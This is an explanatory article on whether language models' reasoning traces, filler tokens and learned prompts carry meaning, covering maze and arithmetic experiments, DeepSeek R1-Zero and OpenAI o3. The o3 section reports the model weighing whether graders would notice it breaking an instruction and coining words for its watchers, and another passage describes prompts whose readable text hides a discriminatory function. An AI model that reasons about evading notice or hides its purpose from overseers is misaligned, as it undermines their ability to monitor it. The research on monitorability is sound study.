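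Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in how many sequential operations they require. Their harder problems require more, and a transformer can do only a limited number in one pass before it has to write out intermediate results. The unfamiliar mazes have different layouts from the training mazes, but the grid is the same size. On this view, the content of the reasoning trace matters once a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing out intermediate results.

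The last row of the table complicates this slightly. In those training traces, the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences were shuffled. The model learned to write shuffled tokens followed by well-formed sentences, and none of its traces passed the checker. It still solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model with no traces. A trace can therefore carry useful results even if it is partly unreadable and wholly invalid by the checker's standard.

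Even the model trained on correct traces wrote more invalid ones as problems got longer. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and at 23 operations 31.6% did. More than half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the mistake.

Puduppully and colleagues also worked out how invalid traces still reached correct answers. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 234 used the wrong quantity at some step but got the same value, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. The written numbers in these traces still lead to the right answer, so each trace could be a faithful record of a flawed computation that happened to work, even though it isn't a valid derivation.

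### Noisy traces in pretrained models

The maze and arithmetic models began with random weights, but Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on A* traces written in structured English. It solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after training on solutions alone, 100.0% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. They describe the results as largely consistent with the main experiment, but the score without traces left almost no room for improvement. They suspect that the model had seen mazes before and only needed to learn the answer format. Correct content clearly helped on DFS mazes, where the model solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% without traces. On Drunkard mazes, it did best without traces.

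Results for question answering are similarly mixed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built short traces with two steps: name the type of question, then quote the relevant fact from the passage. For the incorrect traces they chose a wrong type and a wrong fact, but kept the right answer. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers on three datasets:

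| Dataset and model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

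Incorrect traces gave better results than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. Traces of either kind were much better than no traces in only one comparison, Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct traces did better than incorrect ones. Bhambri and colleagues rightly conclude that correct traces don't guarantee better answers. But an experiment in which traces don't improve the results can't show which of their properties leads to improvement.

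Mathematics is a better test because long traces do help there. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from a stronger reasoning model and damaged the traces in various ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
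| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters and the content of its individual steps matters little. Shuffling the steps did remove the whole benefit, while randomising most of the digits left over half of it. But correct traces had added only 9.6 points, and traces with wrong final answers added 3.2 points fewer, losing a third of the gain. When every digit was random, the model could solve almost nothing, so content evidently matters a good deal when none of it is reliable.

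Swapping traces and shuffling steps also damage the training data in different ways. Swapping gives a maze a coherent trace from a different problem, while shuffling keeps a mathematics problem's own trace but makes it incoherent. Training on swapped traces helped in mazes, and training on shuffled traces did not help in mathematics, which fits the suggestion that models benefit from a consistent pattern. This is weak evidence at most, because the tasks and models differ so much.

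Training on wrong answers has given similar results since then. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained only on traces with wrong final answers reached 97.7% of the mathematical accuracy of models trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the original model. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong answers can be better training material than human-written solutions. But a trace with a wrong answer may be mostly right, and *Shape of Thought* describes the steps in its traces as only partially flawed. These experiments show that developers can filter their data less strictly, but they are much weaker evidence than the maze experiments that a trace can help even when it is irrelevant to its problem.

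Reinforcement learning can make up for much bad training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put realistic errors into solutions to school mathematics problems and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8% when every example was corrupted, but many of the corrupted examples also had wrong final answers, which would lower accuracy regardless of the reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on correct answers then raised accuracy to about 60%, the same level as after training on clean solutions.

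A model that first saw just eight three-line examples with nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% without any examples. Misra and colleagues infer that the examples teach the layout of a solution, and that the model finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning. Eight examples with wrong sums can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so most of what it needed must have come from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

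### The argument against calling the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues draw on the maze and question-answering experiments in their position paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They object to the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace". They argue that the comparison with human thought is wishful and poorly supported, gives users false confidence and leads researchers into unproductive work. They cite a study in which people who saw a trace became more likely to accept a wrong answer. They advise checking the answer itself, with an independent program where possible.

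Kambhampati and colleagues also criticize the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's account of R1, where the model wrote "aha" in the middle of a solution and the developers took this as a sign of insight. They reply that the word only adds one more token to the input for the model's next pass. That is true, but the same is true of a token that records a correct intermediate result. Finding out whether "aha" has any effect would take an experiment that removes it.

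Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They write that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret, which leaves open that some do. They exempt commands a model sends to other software, such as a search engine, because the software must be able to process them.

In place of thoughts, they suggest treating intermediate tokens as learned additions to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes the model more likely to solve it:

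P(the model solves T given T + A) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

Training would then teach the model a function A = f(T) that produces a helpful addition for each task. A doesn't have to be readable to satisfy the inequality. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful.

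Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative, and it rules out very little. A correct long multiplication also makes the right product more likely, so both it and gibberish satisfy the inequality. Testing the idea requires a further claim about which additions work. If the words hardly matter, swapping traces should do little harm. That was true for the mazes but not for the longer arithmetic problems, where only traces with at least some of the right intermediate results helped much.

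It is also unclear how far these results apply to the strongest current models, which are far larger and have had much more training. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's models reason as a human would, and dismissed some earlier critical findings by Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. All the researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that negative results from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models.

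## Filler tokens and learned prompts without readable meaning

In the maze experiments, traces about the wrong maze may have helped because writing any tokens gives a model extra computation. Experiments with filler tokens test that idea more directly. A filler token is the same for every question, such as a dot or a number in a fixed count, so it contains no information about the problem. Some models still answer better with filler, and researchers have recovered parts of the hidden calculation from the models' activations.

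### More room, but no longer a chain

A transformer runs all its layers at every position, even one that holds only a dot, and each layer can use attention to read what the layer below computed at earlier positions. A hundred dots between the question and the answer therefore give the model a hundred extra positions where it can work on the question, and it can use the results when it produces the answer.

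The dots don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. Information moves up one layer at a time, so in a 60-layer model the longest chain from question to answer is 60 layers, with or without dots. A written intermediate result lengthens the chain, because the model produces it at the top layer of one position and reads it in at the bottom layer of the next. With 100 written tokens, the chain can be up to 101 × 60 = 6,060 layers long. Dots don't lengthen the chain even when the model writes them itself, because a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far.

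Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used a problem called 3SUM that suits this kind of parallel work. The input is a list of short numbers, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Take A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. There are six pairs:

| Pair | A+B | A+C | A+D | B+C | B+D | C+D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 70 | 27 | 18 | 97 | 88 | 35 |

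Adding B to the last sum gives 35 + 75 = 00, so the answer is yes. The six sums don't depend on each other, so the model could use six dots to compute them at one layer and check each for a matching third number at the next. The answer position then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that a certain class of transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute functions with filler that they cannot compute without it. They also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which the models could learn with filler but apparently not without it. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers with a reasonable amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in a class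 called TC⁰, roughly those that split into many parallel parts and need only a fixed number of steps. Most theorists believe that this class excludes tasks such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Transformers that write out their reasoning can solve problems outside the class.

### Teaching a small model to use dots

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Pfau and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter transformer with four layers on 10 million 3SUM problems. Half the training examples had dots before the answer, and half had the pair sums written out. On lists of 12 numbers, the model reached 100% accuracy with only dots. A model trained to answer immediately reached 66%, even with five times as many training steps. With six numbers, both models could learn the task.

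The second task was to undo a shift of the digits and then count the pairs of numbers that add up to zero. The last input token specifies the shift, so the model can't compute the answer while it reads the numbers. Accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler tokens and 95.1% with the unshifted numbers written out. These are the best of five runs, and results varied a lot between runs.

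Pfau and colleagues checked whether the dots held useful results by freezing a trained 3SUM model and retraining only its last attention layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of the dots were available. On an easier version that a model can solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples showed the right kind of working. Models trained on dots alone got about 71% on lists of 14 numbers, no better than answering immediately. Examples with step-by-step reasoning, in which later steps depended on earlier results, also failed to help in eight of nine runs. In the mazes, swapped traces helped even though no training example showed the model how to use the extra positions. If extra computation is as hard to learn to use there as it was in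 3SUM, it probably doesn't fully explain that gain.

Another approach adds a special *pause token* to the vocabulary. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, in which models that saw pause tokens throughout pretraining improved on several benchmarks. Introducing the tokens only in later fine-tuning gave mixed results.

### From no benefit to a clear one

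The first tests of filler tokens on large commercial models found no benefit. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant's written reasoning with rows of dots on eight multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy didn't rise on any of them and fell slightly on two. Seven of the eight were weak tests, because even real reasoning changed accuracy by less than five points. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, while dots made no difference. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

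Later models did benefit, without any known training for it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with either a count such as "1 2 3" or repeated copies of the problem before the answer. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.2% to 51.0% with a count to 300, and to 51.2% when it saw the problem five times. Dots and the dummy text *lorem ipsum* worked about as well as counting. The table shows results on 600 generated arithmetic problems:

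| Model | Problem once | Count to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The weaker models gained little or nothing from either filler or repeats. Repeats may help some models more because the early words of a second copy can attend to the entire first copy, while filler contains nothing new to read. The sharp drop for Gemini 3 Pro may partly reflect the scoring. Its developer doesn't let users turn off reasoning, so Greenblatt marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong, and some prompts lead to more of these responses than others. Greenblatt notes that the competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so filler might help only with arithmetic.

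*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), a follow-up, tested recall of facts instead. It used questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, where the model has to find the age before it can look up the element. Adding a count to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The steps are sequential, so filler can't have helped by letting the model do more of them in a row. The layers could probably already carry out two or three steps, and the extra positions made each step more reliable. Every model was close to chance on four-step questions, but Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of them correctly when the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated them. The near-chance results therefore don't show that the models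 have too few layers for four steps.

### Reading the work done at the dots

Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler tokens had barely helped DeepSeek V3 in Greenblatt's arithmetic test, but they helped it a lot on some of Brauer and colleagues' tasks. They raised its accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions like "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

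The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, which turns each one into a ranking of tokens. When this method was used on a model adding two atomic numbers, the first number tended to appear at early dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

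A number can be readable without the model using it, as with the sixth wave in the modular addition network. To test whether the model used the numbers, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same amount to different facts. They replaced the stored values that later positions read from the dots in one question with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For sums of two facts, replacing the values at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing them all, while replacing those at the other 41 positions had little effect.

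They also built a procedure that guesses the hidden values without being told what to look for. It ranks the tokens that stand out across all the dots and gives the top 50 to another language model to interpret. On questions that the models answered correctly, its best version recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values, depending on the task. These tasks make recovery easier because each has a definite intermediate value that a single word or number can express. The procedure might miss a plan, or a calculation spread over directions that don't correspond to words.

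In the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with or without dots, but the dots spread them over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the idea that dots add room for parallel computation while written results add sequential steps, although the comparison covers only one task and relies on inspecting averaged plots.

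### When filler helps for other reasons

Filler can improve answers without a hidden calculation like this. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, prime numbers and repetitions of the word "pause". Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication when the filler was a simple count, and almost every other kind also helped. Filler placed before the question had little effect. This fits the account above, because attention doesn't reach later tokens, so computation at those positions can't use the question.

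Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, behaved differently. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that reduced its performance most when the prompt had no worked examples improved it most when the prompt had ten. Using animal names as filler reduced the larger Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 90.6% to zero, because the model stopped following the required answer format and wrote at length. A model can respond to filler as text even though the filler has no bearing on the question.

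Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, so the model could not compute anything about the question at those dots or numbers. Without worked examples, accuracy on multiplication was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. This small gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in how the answer position distributes its attention. An accuracy gain therefore can't show that a model reasons at the filler positions. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 are much better evidence, because they changed answers in a direction that depended on the contents of the dots.

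### Prompts made of vectors

Unlike filler tokens, which are ordinary text, a *continuous prompt* consists of vectors that need not match any token. A language model's first layer normally receives each token as a vector from the embedding table, but it can accept any vectors of the right length. In *prompt tuning*, developers place a few such vectors before the input and keep all the model's weights fixed while they adjust the vectors by the usual training method until the model does a task well.

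The natural way to read the result is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether that reading has anything to do with the task. They chose a target text in advance and searched for vectors that would do the task *and* read as the target text, by minimising

(error on the task) + γ × (distance from the target text's vectors)

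The distance is the squared difference between the prompt and the embeddings of the target text, divided by the number of tokens. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning. If γ is very large, the search stays at the target text regardless of the task. Khashabi and colleagues found that 0.01 worked well as a compromise. They started each search from the target text.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on five tasks that involve sorting sentences into categories. The 62 target texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection of text. Word overlap compares the nearest words with the target text. An overlap above about 94% usually means that at most one word differs.

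| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to irrelevant text | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt for rating film reviews reads, word for word, as a line of computer code that keeps a number within a range. It scored 50.5%, about the same as the average prompt trained without a target text. Tying a prompt to an accurate description of its task worked no better than tying it to irrelevant text, with an average relative loss of accuracy of about 1.5% in both cases.

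In some examples where the match wasn't perfect, the one wrong word was related to the task. "Terrible" appeared in prompts for rating films, and "Category" in one for sorting news. Someone who knew to look for odd words might learn something from them, but the prompts with a perfect match contain no such words and work nearly as well.

### Why the nearest word can mislead

A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how this is possible. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (1, 0) and that of "code" is (0, 1), and we measure closeness by the dot product, as Khashabi and colleagues did when reading prompts. The vector (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.6 with "good" and 0.5 with "code", so it reads as "good". But if a neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(2y − x) for a vector (x, y), it outputs 0 for the actual embedding of "good" and 0.4 for (0.6, 0.5), a difference that the network can use but that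 is lost when the vector is rounded to the nearest word.

Every word has a region of vectors around it that are all interpreted as that word, and later layers can amplify small differences within that region. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deeper networks can amplify these differences more. In their tests on film reviews, making the prompt resemble irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Prompts of only four tokens left too little freedom to match the target text closely without losing accuracy.

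The experiment by Khashabi and colleagues shows that people can't rely on a prompt's apparent meaning to tell what it does. They point out that a company selling a prompt for ranking job applications could show customers a harmless description while the prompt discriminates against a minority. Because they searched for misleading prompts, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary tuning produces one.

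The logit lens also turns vectors into words by comparing them with a table of token vectors, yet its readings of the dots held up when tested. One reason may be that the lens was applied to late activations. A model uses the same table to turn its last layer's activations into words, but it never rounds its input vectors to the nearest word. Brauer and colleagues decoded only the second half of the layers because the lens is unreliable in early ones. Nobody had trained the activations at the dots to look like particular words, either. The main reason to trust the readings, though, is that Brauer and colleagues knew the correct intermediate values and tested their effect on the answer. The same tests would be useful for models that feed vectors back to themselves as reasoning steps.

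### Unreadable prompts made of real words

Khashabi and colleagues cite a 2020 algorithm by Shin and colleagues that searches for useful prompts made of ordinary tokens and finds ones that people can't read. The model receives exactly these tokens, so the nearest-word reading is exact and better decoding of the vectors would not make the prompts readable. These prompts fit the conjecture that intermediate tokens act as learned additions to a prompt.

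One might try to fix this by searching for prompts that are both useful and fluent, for example by maximising

P(correct answers given the prompt) × P(the prompt's nearest words as ordinary text)

Khashabi and colleagues warn that a search through continuous vectors for a prompt that is both effective and fluent can find vectors that do the task but correspond to a fluent sentence about something else. Typing that sentence in would give the model different vectors, which might not work.

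## Strange and mixed-language reasoning text in large language models

Shin and colleagues' algorithm finds unreadable prompts because it searches for any tokens that help. Outcome-based reinforcement learning similarly rewards any text that leads to correct answers, and some reasoning models trained this way write text that is hard to read. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways that make no obvious sense. Both models still solved difficult problems, so the odd text may have helped them in ways readers can't follow, or it may have had no effect.

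### DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. The developers suggest this happened because the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned mostly from text in those two languages. The reward didn't favour either language, so training did not encourage the model to stay in the language of the question.

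This is a mild kind of illegibility, because someone who knows both languages can still follow the text. DeepSeek wanted a better product for users, though, so it trained R1 differently. The developers collected R1-Zero's attempts at thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote more of them in the same style, translating the reasoning into the language of the question, and people checked the results. The developers fine-tuned the base model on these examples and followed this with reinforcement learning that included an extra reward:

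language reward = words in the target language / all words

A 1,000-word trace with 900 English words gets a language reward of 0.9 on an English question. Even this small penalty can matter, because DeepSeek's procedure scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its total reward is above or below the average for that question. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct and use the right tags, but eight get 1.0 for language and eight get 0.9. The language rewards average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the final scores are +1 and −1. On questions the model reliably solves, a few stray words can determine which attempts training makes more likely.

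DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's traces became less consistent in language as training went on. With it, they stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable output.

The full-size models differ in much more than the language reward:

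| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after curated examples | After reinforcement learning with language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

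To get from the fourth column to the final R1, the developers fine-tuned on about 800,000 further examples and ran more reinforcement learning.

Kambhampati and colleagues write in their position paper that accuracy worsened when DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero on curated, readable reasoning. DeepSeek's results support this only in part. The model trained on curated examples scored 18.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME, but DeepSeek had trained it from the base model, not from R1-Zero. At that stage it had received no reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had received 10,400 steps. Training on the curated examples still raised AIME accuracy well above the 15.6% that the base model scored at the start of R1-Zero's training.

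The final R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and coding but lower on the Chinese olympiad and science. So much else had changed by then that these differences can't be attributed to readability. The 7-billion-parameter experiment is a cleaner test of the language reward, and it showed a small loss in performance. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that DeepSeek measured no improvement in the validity of the traces, a fair criticism if anyone wants to use them as explanations.

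R1's conversational tone also came from this process, partly because annotators made the training examples sound like a person thinking aloud. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek's developers say that users find first-person reasoning more engaging but acknowledge that it may create unwarranted trust. They attribute the vivid reasoning style mainly to their own engineering, not to human-like intelligence.

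### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI published examples of o3's reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an article by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. The examples come from a version of o3 that had undergone reinforcement learning for capabilities but not yet safety training. In one test scenario, the model is told not to use code and considers whether anyone would notice if it did. It writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation", where "vantage" could mean something like "the record", and decides to follow the instruction. In another, the model writes "(makes illusions)" in the middle of a sentence about how its answers will be graded, and the words add nothing a reader can identify. It also writes "Myself" where a person would write "I".

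Some words changed meaning during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across successive versions of the model. Early versions rarely used these words. Later versions used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be grading the test. Finding these words took extensive manual review. They can mislead a reader more than apparent nonsense such as "disclaim" and "illusions", which is easy to notice because it doesn't fit the sentence. A reader can take "scoreboard" literally and never realise that it means something else.

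The word "Redwood" is a similar case. OpenAI's article quotes the evaluator METR, which noted that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to groups such as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their own tests, the o3 version wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

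### Explanations for the odd words

Researchers and others discussed possible explanations in the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One is that the model consistently uses the words to mean something that isn't in the dictionary. "Watchers" and "Redwood" fit this explanation well, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya could tell from context roughly what the words referred to.

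Another explanation is that the text is shorthand. One commenter compares o3's reasoning before safety training to personal notes typed on a phone, which only the writer understands. Developers often penalise long traces, which would encourage abbreviation. But o3 has also written "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", where the repeated word saves no space. The post itself adds that even text that looks abbreviated may imitate human shorthand without being especially efficient.

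The words could also be a useless by-product of training. Reinforcement learning scores an attempt as a whole, so if "illusions" happens to appear in several successful attempts, training makes the word more likely even though it contributed nothing. Over many questions, such accidents should mostly cancel out. But training takes a limited number of steps, and rewarding correct answers doesn't remove a harmless habit the model has already picked up.

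Finally, the language may drift. If a model gets no reward for using words in their normal sense, their meanings can gradually change, much as isolated groups of people develop dialects. Unlike shorthand, drifted language is no more efficient than English, and unlike residue, its words still carry meaning.

Each of these explanations may be true of different words. A commenter who worked on OpenAI's study says that the extreme repetitions in the released o3 came almost entirely from safety training, and that earlier reinforcement learning for capabilities had changed what words meant but hadn't produced the loops. Another participant describes a trace that repeats the same 14-word phrase 14 times. Both think such loops probably have no function. On this account, "watchers" is an example of drift, and the long strings of "disclaim" come from a later stage of training.

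Experiments on the text could separate some of the explanations. Researchers could take a trace that contains odd words, edit it, and have the model continue from there many times, as Du and colleagues did with the geometry problem. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Delete the odd words | Translate them into plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Private meaning or drift | Answers get worse | Answers stay as good |
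| Shorthand | Answers get worse | Answers stay as good, but the text gets longer |
| Residue | No change | No change |

Deleting words could also harm answers by removing positions where the model computes something, as at the filler dots. Replacing the words with dots would test for this. If the dots work as well as "disclaim", only the position matters. Drift and private meaning predict the same result here, because drift describes how a private meaning arises. Repeating the training from the same starting point would help test for drift, because random drift should produce different words in each run.

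Nobody in the discussion cites a complete set of results like these. Some participants note that models seem confused when a user types the odd words into a prompt. Others reply that this is weak evidence, because OpenAI's models handle prompts and reasoning as separate channels, and a word might have a special meaning in only one of them.

### Is strange text the normal result of this training?

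The same commenters disagree about whether reinforcement learning would make most models' text drift. One points out that no other company's models, including more capable ones, write anything as strange as o3 does. This suggests that something particular to o3 caused the strangeness, such as a bad starting point or a flaw in its training. The commenter who worked on the OpenAI study replies that other companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, as DeepSeek did with R1. If so, those models' readable traces don't show whether their text would drift without that training.

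R1-Zero should be informative, because DeepSeek rewarded only its answers and its use of tags. A study cited in the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours* gave R1-Zero an illegibility score of 4.59 and R1 a score of 4.30. The gap is small given how much work DeepSeek put into making R1 readable. The commenter who cites these figures distrusts R1's score because they found its traces much easier to read than o3's. Claude models, whose reasoning is also in clear English, are no easier to interpret as evidence. According to the same commenter, Anthropic directly supervised its models' reasoning text until the 4.5 generation, and later models still learned from earlier models' traces before reinforcement learning.

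OpenAI's later models don't settle the matter either, because they may share a base model with o3 or have learned from its traces, and so aren't independent examples of the same development. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain familiar oddities such as "marinade" and "illusions". Language mixing also continued. According to a system card quoted in the discussion, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo Research, which tested the model, found that these words often made sense as substitutes for English ones. They were also more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops, so non-Latin words can be meaningful in some passages and a symptom of malfunction in others.

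### What helps a model and what helps a reader

More readable traces can also be less useful for training, even when every trace is in ordinary English. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of trace for training smaller models. They used CoTemp, a question-answering dataset that also appeared in their experiments with incorrect traces, and took 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing. The traces were R1's own text, summaries of that text, explanations written afterwards by GPT-4o-mini, and short correct traces generated by a program. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, all except Qwen3-8B. The program's traces were among the least helpful.

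Four groups of 25 people then rated one kind of trace each, using the same five questions. R1's traces came last on every measure of interpretability. On the five-point scale:

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It agrees with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
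| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The difference between R1's traces and the program's is unlikely to be due to chance. The test statistic that Bhambri and colleagues report for interpretability implies that a randomly chosen reader of the program's traces would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of R1's about 74% of the time, counting ties as half.

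The cause of the mismatch is less clear. R1's traces are long and come from a much stronger model, while the program's are short and follow a fixed pattern. Longer traces give a small model more to learn from and a reader more to get through, so length alone could have made R1's traces both more useful and less popular. Testing whether readability itself makes traces worse for training would require clear and unclear traces of equal length and content. The experiment does show that people's ratings are a poor guide to which traces will train a good model. The average rating for R1's traces was near the middle of the scale, which means that many readers could still follow them.

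### Do traces make people believe wrong answers?

Readers often use a trace to decide whether to trust an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the basics but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from R1, four right and four wrong, and received a bonus for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

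| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
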